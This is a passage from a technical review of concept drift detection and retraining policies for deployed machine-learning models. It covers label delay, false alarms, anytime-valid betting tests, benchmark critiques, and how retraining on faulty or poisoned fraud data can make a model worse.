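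Real changes usually affect the inputs too. Suppose 5,000 of every 100,000 payments are large and come from new devices, and 200 of those are fraudulent. If criminals add 455 more, the fraud rate among such payments rises from 4% to 12%, and their share of all payments rises from 5.0% to 5.4%. A large bank could detect that increase in share. But 455 extra payments from honest customers with new phones would raise the share by the same amount, while the fraud rate would fall to 3.7%. Unless other inputs differ, the bank needs labels to tell which change has occurred.

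*Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free detectors share KSWIN's assumption that the inputs and the relationship between inputs and labels change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) proposes such a detector and acknowledges that it can find only changes that involve the inputs. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes an attempt to reduce label-free detectors' alarms over harmless changes by tracking the relationship, P(Y|X), indirectly. However, no indirect method can work if the relationship reverses while the inputs stay the same.

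### Late labels mean late alarms

A detector that uses labels has to wait for them. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) reports a benchmark in which a detector that used labels found a change in the relationship after 1,300 examples when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they came 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 examples late. The delay in detecting input shift stayed the same.

For loans, waiting for the first labels can take much longer than collecting enough of them for the test. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, learns each outcome after 24 months, and needs 3,000 outcomes from after a change to detect it. The detector raises the alarm 27 months after the change, when the lender has already made 27,000 loans with an outdated model. A lender ten times as large would collect the 3,000 outcomes in about nine days, but it would still wait 24 months for the first one.

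Late labels can also bias an estimate. Prati and Faria show that this happens if the outcome affects the delay, whereas a delay unrelated to the model and the outcome only makes the estimate out of date. A lender learns of a default when it happens, but of a full repayment only at the end of the loan. Six months after a change, every known outcome among the new loans is a default, so a detector that counts only known outcomes would calculate a default rate of 100%. The lender can avoid this by comparing the share of new loans that defaulted within six months with the same figure for older loans.

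Such partial outcomes also allow earlier alarms. Sanderink studied a model that ranks up to 100 American shares by their expected returns over 20 trading days. Monitoring the rankings' performance partway through that period gave alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slower index that used complete outcomes. The study was a simulation on past data from one group of shares.

In card fraud, an account's later payments arrive before the labels do. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, more than 90% of accounts had another payment within a day of the first fraud. These payments may help the bank catch the criminal, but they are inputs, so they don't remove the need for labels.

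Fraud investigators supply a few labels quickly. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) simulated this on two sets of European card payments, with 160,000 to 173,000 payments a day, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the simulation, investigators checked the 100 payments a day that the model rated riskiest. All other labels arrived after seven days, on the assumption that customers would have reported any fraud by then. The table shows the share of the 100 daily alerts that were fraudulent, for random forests trained on different data.

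| Training data | 2013–14 payments | 2014 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 700 checked alerts from the last seven days | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| 16 days of payments with delayed labels | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both, pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| One model for each, with their scores averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

The 700 alerts were more useful than about 2.6 million older payments. One reason may be that they were more recent. Another is that they were risky cases, like the ones the model had to rank, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the delay.

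These early labels leave a serious gap for a drift detector because they cover only the payments that trigger alerts, about 0.06% of the total. Even the best system caught only about 70 of some 304 frauds a day. Investigators will notice within days if the model starts to flag honest customers. But if criminals invent a kind of fraud that the model rates as safe, it never reaches the investigators, so their labels are the same as if it did not exist, and the bank learns of it only from complaints.

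### Repeated tests and false alarms

Having labels does not solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose a detector tests fresh data every day at the 5% level, so that each test has a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a detector tests for drift every day with a 5% false-alarm limit per test, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 95% after 60 days. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) notes that someone who checks a model this way for a year will almost certainly see false alarms. A limit of 0.26% per test would keep the risk at 5% over 20 days, but keeping it there for a whole year would require a limit of about 0.014%. Stricter limits make the detector miss more real changes.

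Detectors often test overlapping data after every new example, which makes the alarms less independent but far more numerous. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured this effect on AI judges, language models that score the output of other AI systems. To check whether a judge had changed, Li had it repeatedly re-score 200 items that people had already rated and compared the two sets of scores. A common method is to run a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, on a rolling window after each new score. When the judge had not changed, this method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries. When the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms for chatbot answers came before the change.

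ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, but Farran points out that this doesn't limit the chance over a whole stream. With a limit of 0.002 per step, the limits add up to 100% after 500 steps. The true chance of a false alarm by then is probably much lower, since ADWIN's threshold is cautious, but the guarantee no longer keeps it below 100%.

Oda's benchmark shows how hard it is to avoid both false alarms and misses. It used artificial streams of 20,000 examples, with ten runs of each type, and any change came halfway through. In the SEA streams, the threshold separating the classes moves. In the STAGGER streams, a new rule replaces the old one. In other streams, only the inputs shift or nothing changes. Oda tested each detector at its usual settings, then tried to tune it to raise no false alarms on separate unchanged streams.

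| Detector | False alarms, usual settings | Missed changes, usual settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | Still missed 60% of SEA changes |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | No setting without false alarms |
| EDDM | 100% | Not measurable | No setting without false alarms |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | Missed all SEA changes |

The SEA change was fairly small. Retraining after it raised accuracy from 86.7% to about 92%, compared with a rise from 60% to 86% on the STAGGER streams. A strict threshold is most likely to miss small changes. DDM's false alarms contrast with its 2004 results on census data, where it raised none, but that was a single dataset.

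Oda's detector had no false alarms in 40 runs and no misses in 30, although it took 500 to 1,650 examples to raise an alarm. Oda designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and with 40 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. The results for the older detectors are more informative because they come from several settings of well-known methods.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

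*The Window Dilemma* raises the more basic objection that drift detection is ill-posed, meaning that the question a detector tries to answer has no definite answer. Detectors usually split a window of data and compare the two parts, so the result depends on the choice of window and split. It is also usually impossible to check whether an alarm matches a real change.

How much the split matters depends on whether the change is sudden or gradual. In a window of 2,000 labelled predictions, the error rate could go from 10% to 30% in a single jump after example 1,500, or it could rise steadily throughout the window. The table shows how much higher the error rate is after the split than before it.

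| Split after example | Sudden change | Steady change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.7 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 1,500 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 1,750 | 17.1 points | 10 points |

With a sudden change, a rise appears at every split and is largest at the true date, so a detector that tries every split, as ADWIN does, can estimate when the change happened. A badly placed split makes the change look smaller and delays the alarm, but the change is real whichever split the detector uses.

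When the error rate rises steadily, the difference between its averages before and after a split is half of the total rise across the window, wherever the split falls. A window of 1,000 examples would contain half as much change and show a difference of only 5 points, so the measured size of the drift depends on the length of the window. A steady change also has no single date. ADWIN would be most likely to cut near the middle of the window, where its threshold is lowest, so the date it reported would mostly reflect the window. The objection is correct in this case, although the error rate did rise.

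An operator can avoid the problem by asking a more specific question. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a set tolerance. This question has a definite answer whether the change is slow or sudden. The operator still has to choose the tolerance and, for seasonal data like the ice-cream sales, a suitable baseline.

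Nobody can verify drift in most real data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues saw the precision of their alerts drop in December 2013 and suspected Christmas shopping, but they had no record of when the relationship changed. They created sudden changes by joining payments from autumn 2013 to payments from summer 2014. Averaging the two separate models beat pooling the data by 27, 3 and 13 percentage points before the three joins, and by 14, 20 and 13 points after them. The lead grew only in the second test, so only that test suggests that the separate models adapted faster.

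Some sudden changes have known dates, such as the redefinition of a category of antibiotic resistance. Researchers can also create sudden changes at known times. In the INSECTS stream, which *The Window Dilemma* uses in its tests, experimenters controlled the temperature, and the records list five change points. Oda's method detected all five and recognised when an earlier temperature had returned. A slow change has no single date, so even with perfect records no one could tell whether an alarm came at the right moment.

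Researchers don't need to verify each alarm to learn how often a detector raises false ones. They can run the detector on streams they know to be stable, or mathematically prove a limit on its false-alarm rate.

*The Window Dilemma* also argues that, for both kinds of change, better accuracy after an alarm does not show that the alarm was right. Retraining on recent data often helps anyway, and models tend to predict better when their detectors raise more alarms, up to a point. Without dismissing detection, the paper argues that a yes-or-no alarm gives too little information and that researchers should work on where and how the data changed.

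Oda's detector uses two classifiers to predict whether an example is old or new, one from the inputs alone and the other from the inputs and the outcome. If including the outcome makes the prediction more accurate, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. If the inputs predict the date and the outcome doesn't improve the prediction, the change is input shift. The method needs labels and some overlap between old and new inputs. For example, if all of a bank's payments move to a new app and the old data contains no comparable payments, even complete labels can't show whether the relationship changed.

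### Tests that remain valid however often they run

Repeated testing need not produce unlimited false alarms. Some tests, called anytime-valid, let the operator look at the result after every example and stop at any moment. Many of them work like a bet. Suppose the bank knows that its model's error rate is 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that errors have become more common. Each wrong prediction triples the money, and each right one multiplies it by 7/9. While the error rate stays at 10%, the average result is

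0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, says that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If the bank raises an alarm at $20, its total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

If the error rate rises to 30% at the start, the money typically grows by about 17% per example and reaches $20 after about 20 examples. During a stable period, it shrinks by about 11% per example, so almost nothing is left to bet after 1,000 examples. Farran solves this by dividing the $1 among many gamblers, one starting at each example t with a share of 1/(t(t+1)). These shares add up to $1, so the guarantee still holds.

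The gambler who starts after 1,000 stable examples has about a millionth of a dollar and must multiply it by 20 million. If the error rate rises to 30%, that takes about 110 examples, compared with 104 for DDM. After 10,000 stable examples, it takes about 140, compared with 308 for DDM. If the error rate rises only to 12%, and the bets suit that rate, the gamblers need about 8,000 examples after 1,000 stable ones and about 10,000 after 10,000. In the second case DDM needed only about 4,800, but it has no guarantee against false alarms. The gamblers' figures are also optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the bank knows the old error rate and correctly guesses the new one.

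Farran's full method requires neither. It records where each outcome fell within the range the model predicted and ranks that position among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method learns which ranks have become more common and bets on them. It assumes that the positions are independent and follow one distribution while the model is stable, so a weekly cycle in a bank's errors could cause a false alarm. The signal also fades as examples from after the change join the comparison. On an artificial benchmark, the method detected drift about as often as the best existing detectors, but it took much longer when the drift affected only some inputs.

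On Li's streams, a betting test had a 3% false-alarm rate, far below the z-test's. It detected a real but subtle update to the judge in 97% of runs for chatbot answers and 83% for summaries. A Page–Hinkley test that Li tuned to limit false alarms detected the same update in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

The guarantee usually covers only the time up to the first alarm. If the operator resets the test after each alarm with a new 5% allowance, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent rounds can reach 40%. Oda suggests making the allowance smaller after every reset. Implementation details can also break the guarantee. Oda reimplemented WATCH, a monitor that combines this kind of betting with estimates of how the inputs have shifted. The reimplementation detected large changes within 34 to 51 examples, but no setting Oda tried prevented false alarms on two of five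 new unchanged streams.

### Labelling a small sample

These tests control false alarms but still need labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that makes no assumption about the kind of shift but requires a labelled stream. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels by letting another model guess the rest and using a small labelled sample to correct the guesses:

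estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, using guessed labels + (error on the sample, using true labels − error on the sample, using guessed labels)

Suppose the guessed labels give an error rate of 6% on 100,000 cases. On a sample of 500, the guessed labels give 7% and the true labels give 9%. The corrected estimate is 6 + (9 − 7) = 8%. This estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, although bad guesses make it less precise. The bank must draw the sample at random from the same period as the unlabelled cases, so it cannot use its alerts.

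Random sampling takes a lot of checking when the outcome is rare. If the investigators in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' study checked 100 random payments a day instead of the riskiest, they would find about one fraud every five days. A formula in Prati and Faria's paper gives about 16 days, plus any label delay, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say companies would not accept investigators spending time on many uninteresting payments.

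Zhang and colleagues' test can also be slow to detect a change because it averages errors over the whole time since deployment. If the error rate is 5% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 67 weeks to exceed 7%, even with perfect labels. Resetting the average periodically would shorten this delay, but each reset needs its own allowance for false alarms.

An operator could choose more informative cases to label, but this can hide drift. Many methods select the cases about which the model is least certain, so they can miss the errors of a model that remains confident after the relationship between inputs and labels has reversed. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, warn that selection methods designed for stable data can work poorly when the data drift. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes asking for labels only when a preliminary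 test suggests a change. If that test uses only the inputs, a change in the relationship that leaves the inputs the same will not trigger a request for labels.

Li's fixed set of rated items takes less rating work because the judge can score the same items repeatedly. This works because the judge is what may have changed. But a bank that reran its frozen model on old payments would get the same results every time, even if criminals had changed their methods.

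### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

The remaining option is to use the model's own probabilities in place of labels, as Prati and Faria do in their interim estimate. This works for some kinds of input shift. For example, if payments with uncertain scores become more common, the estimated error rises, as it should.

Estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence fails under concept drift. If the relationship between inputs and labels reversed, a fully confident model would still appear to be always right. Zhang and colleagues observe that monitors without labels have to assume that the model's probabilities match the outcomes, which is difficult to check.

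Prati and Faria adjust the probabilities as labels arrive. This helps only if the delay is short compared with the period over which the bank measures performance, and if whether a label arrives doesn't depend on the outcome or on inputs other than the model's score. If every label takes longer than that period to arrive, the estimate consists entirely of the model's own predicted probabilities. The bank never learns whether a declined payment was fraudulent, so it can check the estimate for those payments only by approving some at random.

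## Do systems that detect drift predict better than systems that update blindly?

A detector that raises late or false alarms is still useful if the system using it predicts better than one that updates without it. Researchers have compared the two kinds of system for more than a decade, and the earliest warnings were about the data used in the comparisons.

### The Electricity benchmark

Many comparisons use the Australian electricity records on which Gama and colleagues tested DDM in 2004. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) reports that more than 40 drift experiments had used them by January 2013. The dataset contains 45,312 half-hourly records, and the task is to predict whether the price is up or down. The correct label is "down" for 58% of the records.

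Žliobaitė tried a rule that ignores the inputs and predicts that the next label will be the same as the last one. If the labels were independent, the rule would be right whenever two labels in a row happened to match:

0.58² + 0.42² = 51%

On the real data it was right 85% of the time. The label changes only about once every seven records, or every three and a half hours. One reason is that "up" means above the average of the past day, and a price well above that average at three o'clock is usually still above it at half past three.

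Žliobaitė then considered a detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the system discards all earlier records and predicts whichever label has been more common since the alarm. If the alarm never goes off, the system always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. If it goes off after every record, the system becomes the same-as-last rule and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rose as random alarms became more frequent.

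High accuracy on these records therefore doesn't prove that a detector found any drift. Of the 17 published results that Žliobaitė collected, 11 fell below the simple rule's 85.3%, including 76.6% for an ADWIN system and 80.8% for Dynamic Weighted Majority.

Several comparisons described earlier use the same data. In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's test, for instance, CARA and retraining after ADWIN alarms both scored around 70%. The same-as-last rule has an advantage over both because it sees each label within half an hour, whereas those models processed batches of about 450 records. Even so, such a score is weak evidence of how well a method handles drift.

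The rule would not help the bank. Its labels arrive weeks late, and it would never catch fraud by predicting that a payment is honest because the last one was.

### Resets on a schedule and at random

Researchers commonly evaluate a drift detector by replacing the model after each alarm and measuring the resulting accuracy. In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Albert Bifet, who had helped to develop ADWIN, showed that a procedure that detects no change at all can improve accuracy in this test. This happens because of temporal dependence, the tendency of examples close together in time to resemble each other. A model trained on the latest examples then predicts the next one well, whether or not anything has drifted.

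Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, reports that in Bifet's experiments, rebuilding the model each time a fixed number of examples had arrived gave better accuracy than any detector tested. Komorniczak's own experiments use random alarms instead of a real detector, raised about as often as drifts occur, on 500 artificial streams with 3 to 25 sudden changes each.

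Accuracy was most closely linked to the share of drifts that the alarms missed, and was higher when they missed fewer. It also rose with the number of false alarms, though this link was weaker. A system that raises alarms constantly misses no drifts, so judging systems by accuracy favors it.

The design made false alarms almost harmless. Each model stayed frozen between alarms and had presumably learned from a single batch of 200 examples, so a false alarm replaced it with another that was about as good. A reset could do much more harm to a model that has been learning for months.

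### Tests on eleven real streams

*The Window Dilemma* argues that drift detection is ill-posed and compares 22 methods on 11 real data streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples. The researchers combined two simple learners, naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree, with four detectors, one of them in two versions, and reset the learner after each alarm. They also reset the same learners on a fixed schedule, usually every 60 examples.

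The other methods were forests of decision trees. Adaptive Random Forest uses drift detectors, while Aggregated Mondrian Forest learns from each example without them. The researchers also retrained ordinary random forests at fixed intervals, using either the latest batch or all the data so far. The table shows accuracy on three of the streams and each method's median rank over all 11, where 1 is best.

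| Method | Detector | Electricity | Insects, sudden changes | Weather | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, never reset | No | 76.3% | 53.6% | 69.6% | 17 |
| Naive Bayes, reset after ADWIN alarms | Yes | 82.3% | 63.2% | 70.7% | 16 |
| Naive Bayes, reset on a schedule | No | 86.3% | 54.2% | 73.2% | 12 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | Yes | 88.3% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 2 |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest | No | 85.0% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 3 |
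| Random forest, retrained on latest batch | No | 81.9% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 4 |
| Random forest, retrained on all data so far | No | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.1% | 3 |
| Random forest, never retrained | No | 62.6% | 55.8% | 72.8% | 14 |
| Same-as-last rule | No | 84.8% | 25.0% | 68.1% | 22 |

The choice of learner mattered more than whether the system detected drift. Naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree had median ranks of 9 or worse with every detector and schedule, whereas every forest that kept learning ranked between 2 and 4. Methods without a detector had the best accuracy on eight of the eleven streams, and Adaptive Random Forest had the best on the other three.

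Detection did help the simple learners on the insect stream with sudden changes. Resetting the Hoeffding tree after ADWIN alarms raised its accuracy from 54.9% to 61.3%, while resetting it every 60 examples lowered accuracy to 40.0%. The stream has six classes, so a model sees at most about ten examples of each in 60 examples. The researchers did not try longer intervals on this stream, and resetting every 600 examples might have worked much better.

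Adaptive Random Forest could update after every example, but the ordinary forests had to wait for a batch of 50, 500 or 5,000, depending on the stream. When the researchers made all the forests wait for a full batch, Adaptive Random Forest fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on electricity prices and from 89.4% to 69.7% on forest cover. The random forest retrained on all past data then beat it on eight of the 11 streams. Much of Adaptive Random Forest's original lead probably came from using each label immediately, which the bank could not do.

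Retraining on all the data also beat retraining on only the latest batch for eight streams, but not for electricity prices or either insect stream. Hinder and colleagues similarly found that outdated examples often improved models trained on little data.

These results are good evidence that a strong learner with a plain retraining schedule can match specialised drift methods. They are weaker evidence against drift detectors themselves, because the researchers used default settings throughout and did not test Adaptive Random Forest with its detectors switched off, which would have shown how much the detectors contributed.

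### Severe and mild drift

Vaquet and Hinder isolated the effect of detection by adding it to models that already adapted continuously. They generated four types of artificial data stream, 500 of each. Each stream had 1,000 examples and one sudden change near the middle. Three kinds of model learned from every example: a Hoeffding tree, logistic regression (a simple linear model) and a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar recent cases. In the versions with detection, an alarm from ADWIN, KSWIN or a third detector also reset the model.

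For comparison, they ran the same models with no resets and with a perfect detector, which reset the model exactly when the change happened.

Detection clearly reduced errors on the Sine streams, where the change reversed the labels, and also helped on the Agrawal streams, which imitate loan decisions. On the SEA streams, where the change is small, even the perfect detector did no better than continuous learning alone. Real detectors did worse, including on streams where they correctly found the change. On the fourth type of stream, detection helped the tree and the linear model a little but not the nearest-neighbour model, which keeps only the latest 200 examples and so soon forgets the old relationship without a reset.

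A simple calculation shows why mild drift can make even a correct alarm harmful. Suppose that a new model makes 40 percentage points more errors than a fully trained one over its first 25 examples, and that this gap then shrinks as 10/n after n examples. Over 500 examples, the new model makes about 40 extra errors:

0.4 × 25 + 10 × ln(500/25) ≈ 40

If the old model's error rate has risen by 80 points because the labels reversed, keeping it for those 500 examples would add about 400 errors, so a reset is clearly worthwhile. If the rise is 5 points, about as large as the SEA change in Oda's benchmark, keeping the old model adds only 25 errors, and a reset makes things worse. The two options break even at a rise of 8 points, or at a larger rise if the old model keeps learning, because its error then falls without a reset.

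A false alarm costs the same 40 errors and gains nothing.

Whether a reset helps also depends on how long the data stay stable after the change. Over 5,000 examples, the new model makes only about 63 extra errors, while the 5-point rise in error rate adds 250. The streams in this study ended about 500 examples after the change, which left little time for a reset to become worthwhile.

Vaquet and Hinder tested 36 combinations of stream, model and detector. More false alarms were associated with a significantly higher error in 26 of them and a lower error in two. Late alarms were associated with a higher error in 23 and a lower error in three. These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way, because a stream that is hard to predict produces more errors, which set off more alarms. The comparison with the perfect detector does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

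The names of artificial streams can mislead readers who compare studies. Komorniczak also used Sine streams, but created the change by restarting the generator with a new random seed, and the model's accuracy hardly changed. The new seed may have produced different examples with the same labelling rule. A detector can therefore look useful on one "Sine stream with sudden drift" and useless on another.

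### Spending a fixed number of retrains

Resets take little compute in these experiments because the models are small. Many operators can fully retrain a model only a few times and freeze it in between. *When to Retrain* covers this case in 3,933 simulated runs, each limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrains.

Each artificial stream had 10,000 examples. The relationship between inputs and labels changed at example 5,000, either suddenly, gradually over 1,000 examples, or back and forth every 1,000 examples. The study compares retraining at equal intervals, retraining when the recent error rate passes a threshold, retraining after ADWIN alarms, and never retraining. It runs each policy once with a frozen model and once with a model that also updates after every example. The table shows accuracy after the change began.

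| Policy | Frozen model: sudden drift | Frozen model: gradual drift | Frozen model: recurring drift | Updated after every example: all drift types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 77.2% |
| ADWIN alarms | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 77.2% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 77.4% |

For the frozen model, retraining at equal intervals beat both triggers by about 9 points after sudden drift, and by 10 and 16 points after gradual drift. When the model updated after every example, the retraining policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. In that setting, ADWIN raised only about one alarm per stream because the model adapted before its errors rose enough to set one off.

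The error threshold failed because of how the study set it. The policy retrains when the error rate over the last 200 examples exceeds 27%, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. Chance alone makes the error rate over 200 examples vary by about

√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200) ≈ 3 percentage points

so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. A stable model would exceed it roughly one time in seven. When retraining was fast, this policy used its entire budget before the drift began and had nothing left afterwards.

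Slower retraining improved the result. In the slow setting, a new model took 520 examples to go into service, and the policy could not trigger another retrain until then. The policy averaged 3.7 retrains before the change and 4.2 after it. Accuracy after sudden drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as retraining at equal intervals. A minimum waiting period between retrains would probably have the same effect, so the result is better evidence about uncontrolled false alarms than about triggers in general.

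Scheduled retrains can also be missed when retraining is slow. With a budget of 20, a retrain was due every 500 examples but took 520 to finish, so every second one was skipped and only about ten ran.

ADWIN had the opposite weakness. With gradual drift, it used only 30% of its budget, because the error rate rose too smoothly to differ sharply between older and newer examples.

The threshold policy was at a disadvantage because the drift always began halfway through, after 5,000 stable examples in which the policy could waste retrains. If the drift had begun after 500 examples, more of the budget would have been left. With recurring drift, the threshold policy did 4 points better than retraining at equal intervals, because it reacted soon after each switch, while the schedule matched the switches only by luck. The 4-point lead could be due to chance.

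The study repeats the comparison on real records of network intrusions and loan defaults, with some artificial drift added. Equal intervals again did best on average with a frozen model. Their lead over ADWIN was 27 points after sudden drift on the intrusion data, but only about 1 point across all drift types on the loan data. Each dataset supplied just three versions of the stream, too few for a reliable significance test.

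The researcher kept only real datasets in which drift measurably harmed a model, so the benefit of retraining is probably larger here than in typical deployments. One rejected dataset, on payment fraud, shows that ADWIN can work poorly when outcomes are rare. Almost half of the dataset's 428 inputs had shifted, but a model's accuracy did not consistently fall. ADWIN still used its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 test configurations.

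The finding that retraining policy stops mattering when a model updates after every example also comes from a narrow setting. The model was linear, so it could learn a new relationship from relatively few examples, and every label arrived immediately. A large neural network could forget useful knowledge if it were updated the same way.

### Fewer retrains for similar accuracy

When every policy gets the same number of retrains, the comparison shows which predicts best. Other studies measure whether a trigger can reduce the number of retrains without losing much accuracy, and triggers look better in those studies.

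The Dutch bank ING forecasts two weeks ahead how much processor time and memory its servers will need. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) compared the bank's monthly retraining with retraining a model at the end of a week only if a drift detector had raised an alarm. They used 16 series of measurements from eight machines over about nine months. The detector tracked features of each series, such as its variance and how strongly each value depended on earlier ones.

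Triggered retraining cut the number of retrains by 50% to 67%. Forecast errors fell for seven series, stayed the same for one and rose for eight, with an average increase of less than 1%. The largest increase was 19%, for memory use on one machine, whose processor forecasts also got 6% worse. Usage on this machine changed suddenly and briefly, then changed again. After each alarm, the detector stops until it has collected enough new data, so it missed some of the later changes. The first retrain also came too early to include much data from the new pattern. For machines like this one, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend a fixed schedule.

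Most of the models in the ING study had fairly steady errors even without retraining, so they had little accuracy to lose from being retrained less often. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have gone from six or seven retrains to two or three. The researchers did not test a schedule with equally few retrains, such as one retrain every two months. That schedule might have matched the trigger; Zanotti's retail forecasts also lost little accuracy with less frequent retraining.

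The same gap limits *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that classify Android malware by family. The researchers sorted the apps by date into batches of 50 and compared training one model on the first batch, training a new model for every batch, and training a new model only when a detector found that the apps' features had changed.

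For a neural network, average accuracy was 82.5% without retraining, 96.7% with a new model for every batch, and 94.9% with the best of three drift detectors. That detector needed about 65% fewer retrains than retraining on every batch, or roughly one retrain for every three batches. The study does not compare it with a fixed schedule of retraining on every third batch, which would have needed about as many retrains.

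The accuracy figures are also optimistic. In each batch, the researchers used 30 apps of the changing family for training and the other 20 for testing, so a newly trained model never had to predict a later period. They also tuned each model's settings on its test apps, because the batches were too small to set others aside. They call the results an upper bound. The comparison between the three policies is fairer than the scores, since all three had the same advantage.

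*Mitigating ML Model Decay in Continuous Integration with Data Drift Detection* (Kazemi Arani, Babar and colleagues, 2023) tested triggers for retraining a model that orders software tests so that teams find faults sooner. The usual advice was to retrain such models after every ten new versions of the software. Retraining only when the distribution of the input data changed saved a lot of training time, but the model's resulting performance varied across the ten software projects tested.

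### Labels and model types

An input-based trigger also reduces the labelling needed. Scheduled retraining needs newly labelled data every time, whereas an operator who waits for alarms can label data only when the inputs have changed. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) applies this to a model that recognises household and office devices by their network traffic. The researchers labelled only the 2.66% of traffic that a detector found unusual and retrained the model on it. Accuracy improved substantially but did not recover as fully as under the best-case strategy, because the detector missed some changed patterns. The method also depends on the inputs changing, which the bank cannot assume.

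The type of prediction affects which detectors work. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) tests ADWIN, DDM and Page–Hinkley with a neural network that forecasts cloud computing workloads. With each detector, the average error was about 0.177, the same as for a model that never adapted. These detectors were designed for errors that are either 0 or 1, but a forecast can be wrong by any amount.

For example, suppose a forecaster's average error is 0.10 and individual errors typically differ from that average by 0.05. DDM's formula assumes they differ by √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30, which is six times too much. Its alarm level is therefore six times too far above the normal error, and it misses increases that a suitable test would find. The paper's own detector compares each new error with the errors on a validation set, which is data held back from training. A study that finds no benefit from triggers may therefore have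 used the wrong detector for its model.

Not all harm from drift calls for a new model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tests an automatic retraining loop for text classifiers that decide a case only when they are confident enough. The loop did not meet the cost criterion that the researchers had set in advance for three kinds of drift. It avoided retraining when a change had not harmed the model, but its cost was about the same as that of simply recalibrating the model's probabilities. When a change did harm the model, the system met its target accuracy more often if it rechecked its confidence threshold in every period instead of waiting for an alarm.

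Label delay reduces the difference in performance between update policies. Suppose the pattern of fraud changes every 60 days and labels arrive 30 days late. For the first 30 days after a change, a bank has no labelled examples of the new pattern, so nightly updates, scheduled retrains and error-based alarms all leave it with an outdated model. If an alarm then leads to a good model five days sooner than a schedule would, the bank has a good model for five more days in every 60. A detector that monitors inputs might detect the change in the first week, but the bank would still have no labelled examples of it to retrain on. The bank could use the warning to investigate, or to label some payments sooner.

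## How retraining can make a deployed model worse

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces for as long as it is in service, because it learns whatever its training data contain, including faults, gaps and the effects of the old model's own decisions. Most comparisons of update policies treat an unnecessary retrain only as wasted money or a brief loss of accuracy.

### Data faults that look like drift

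Suppose a shop sells about 100 tubs of ice cream a day and retrains its sales model on the last four weeks of sales. During one of those weeks, the connection to the till is broken, so sales are recorded as zero.

1. The forecasts for that week look far too high, just as they would if demand had really collapsed.
2. A drift detector raises an alarm, and the shop retrains.
3. The new model trains on 21 days of 100 tubs and 7 days of zero, so it predicts 75.
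4. The shop orders 75 tubs a day and sells out. Its records now show 75 sales a day, which matches the forecast exactly.

Repairing the connection doesn't undo the damage, because the shop can't sell tubs it never ordered. The model's measured error is now zero, so an error-based detector won't detect the problem.

Sadeghian and colleagues define data corruption as a fault that changes the recorded inputs but not the relationship the model should learn. By that definition, adapting to corruption is always a mistake. For example, a model retrained on data from a thermometer that reads two degrees too high works well until an engineer recalibrates the thermometer, and is then wrong by two degrees.

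Criminals can also corrupt data on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. Suppose a bank declines any kind of payment with a fraud rate above 10%, and sees 1,000 payments of one kind each month, of which 80 are fraudulent. Another 70 frauds would raise the rate to 14%, and after a retrain the bank would decline such payments. If the criminals also make 500 harmless payments of the same kind from accounts they control, the rate is only 9.6%, and the bank continues to approve such payments.

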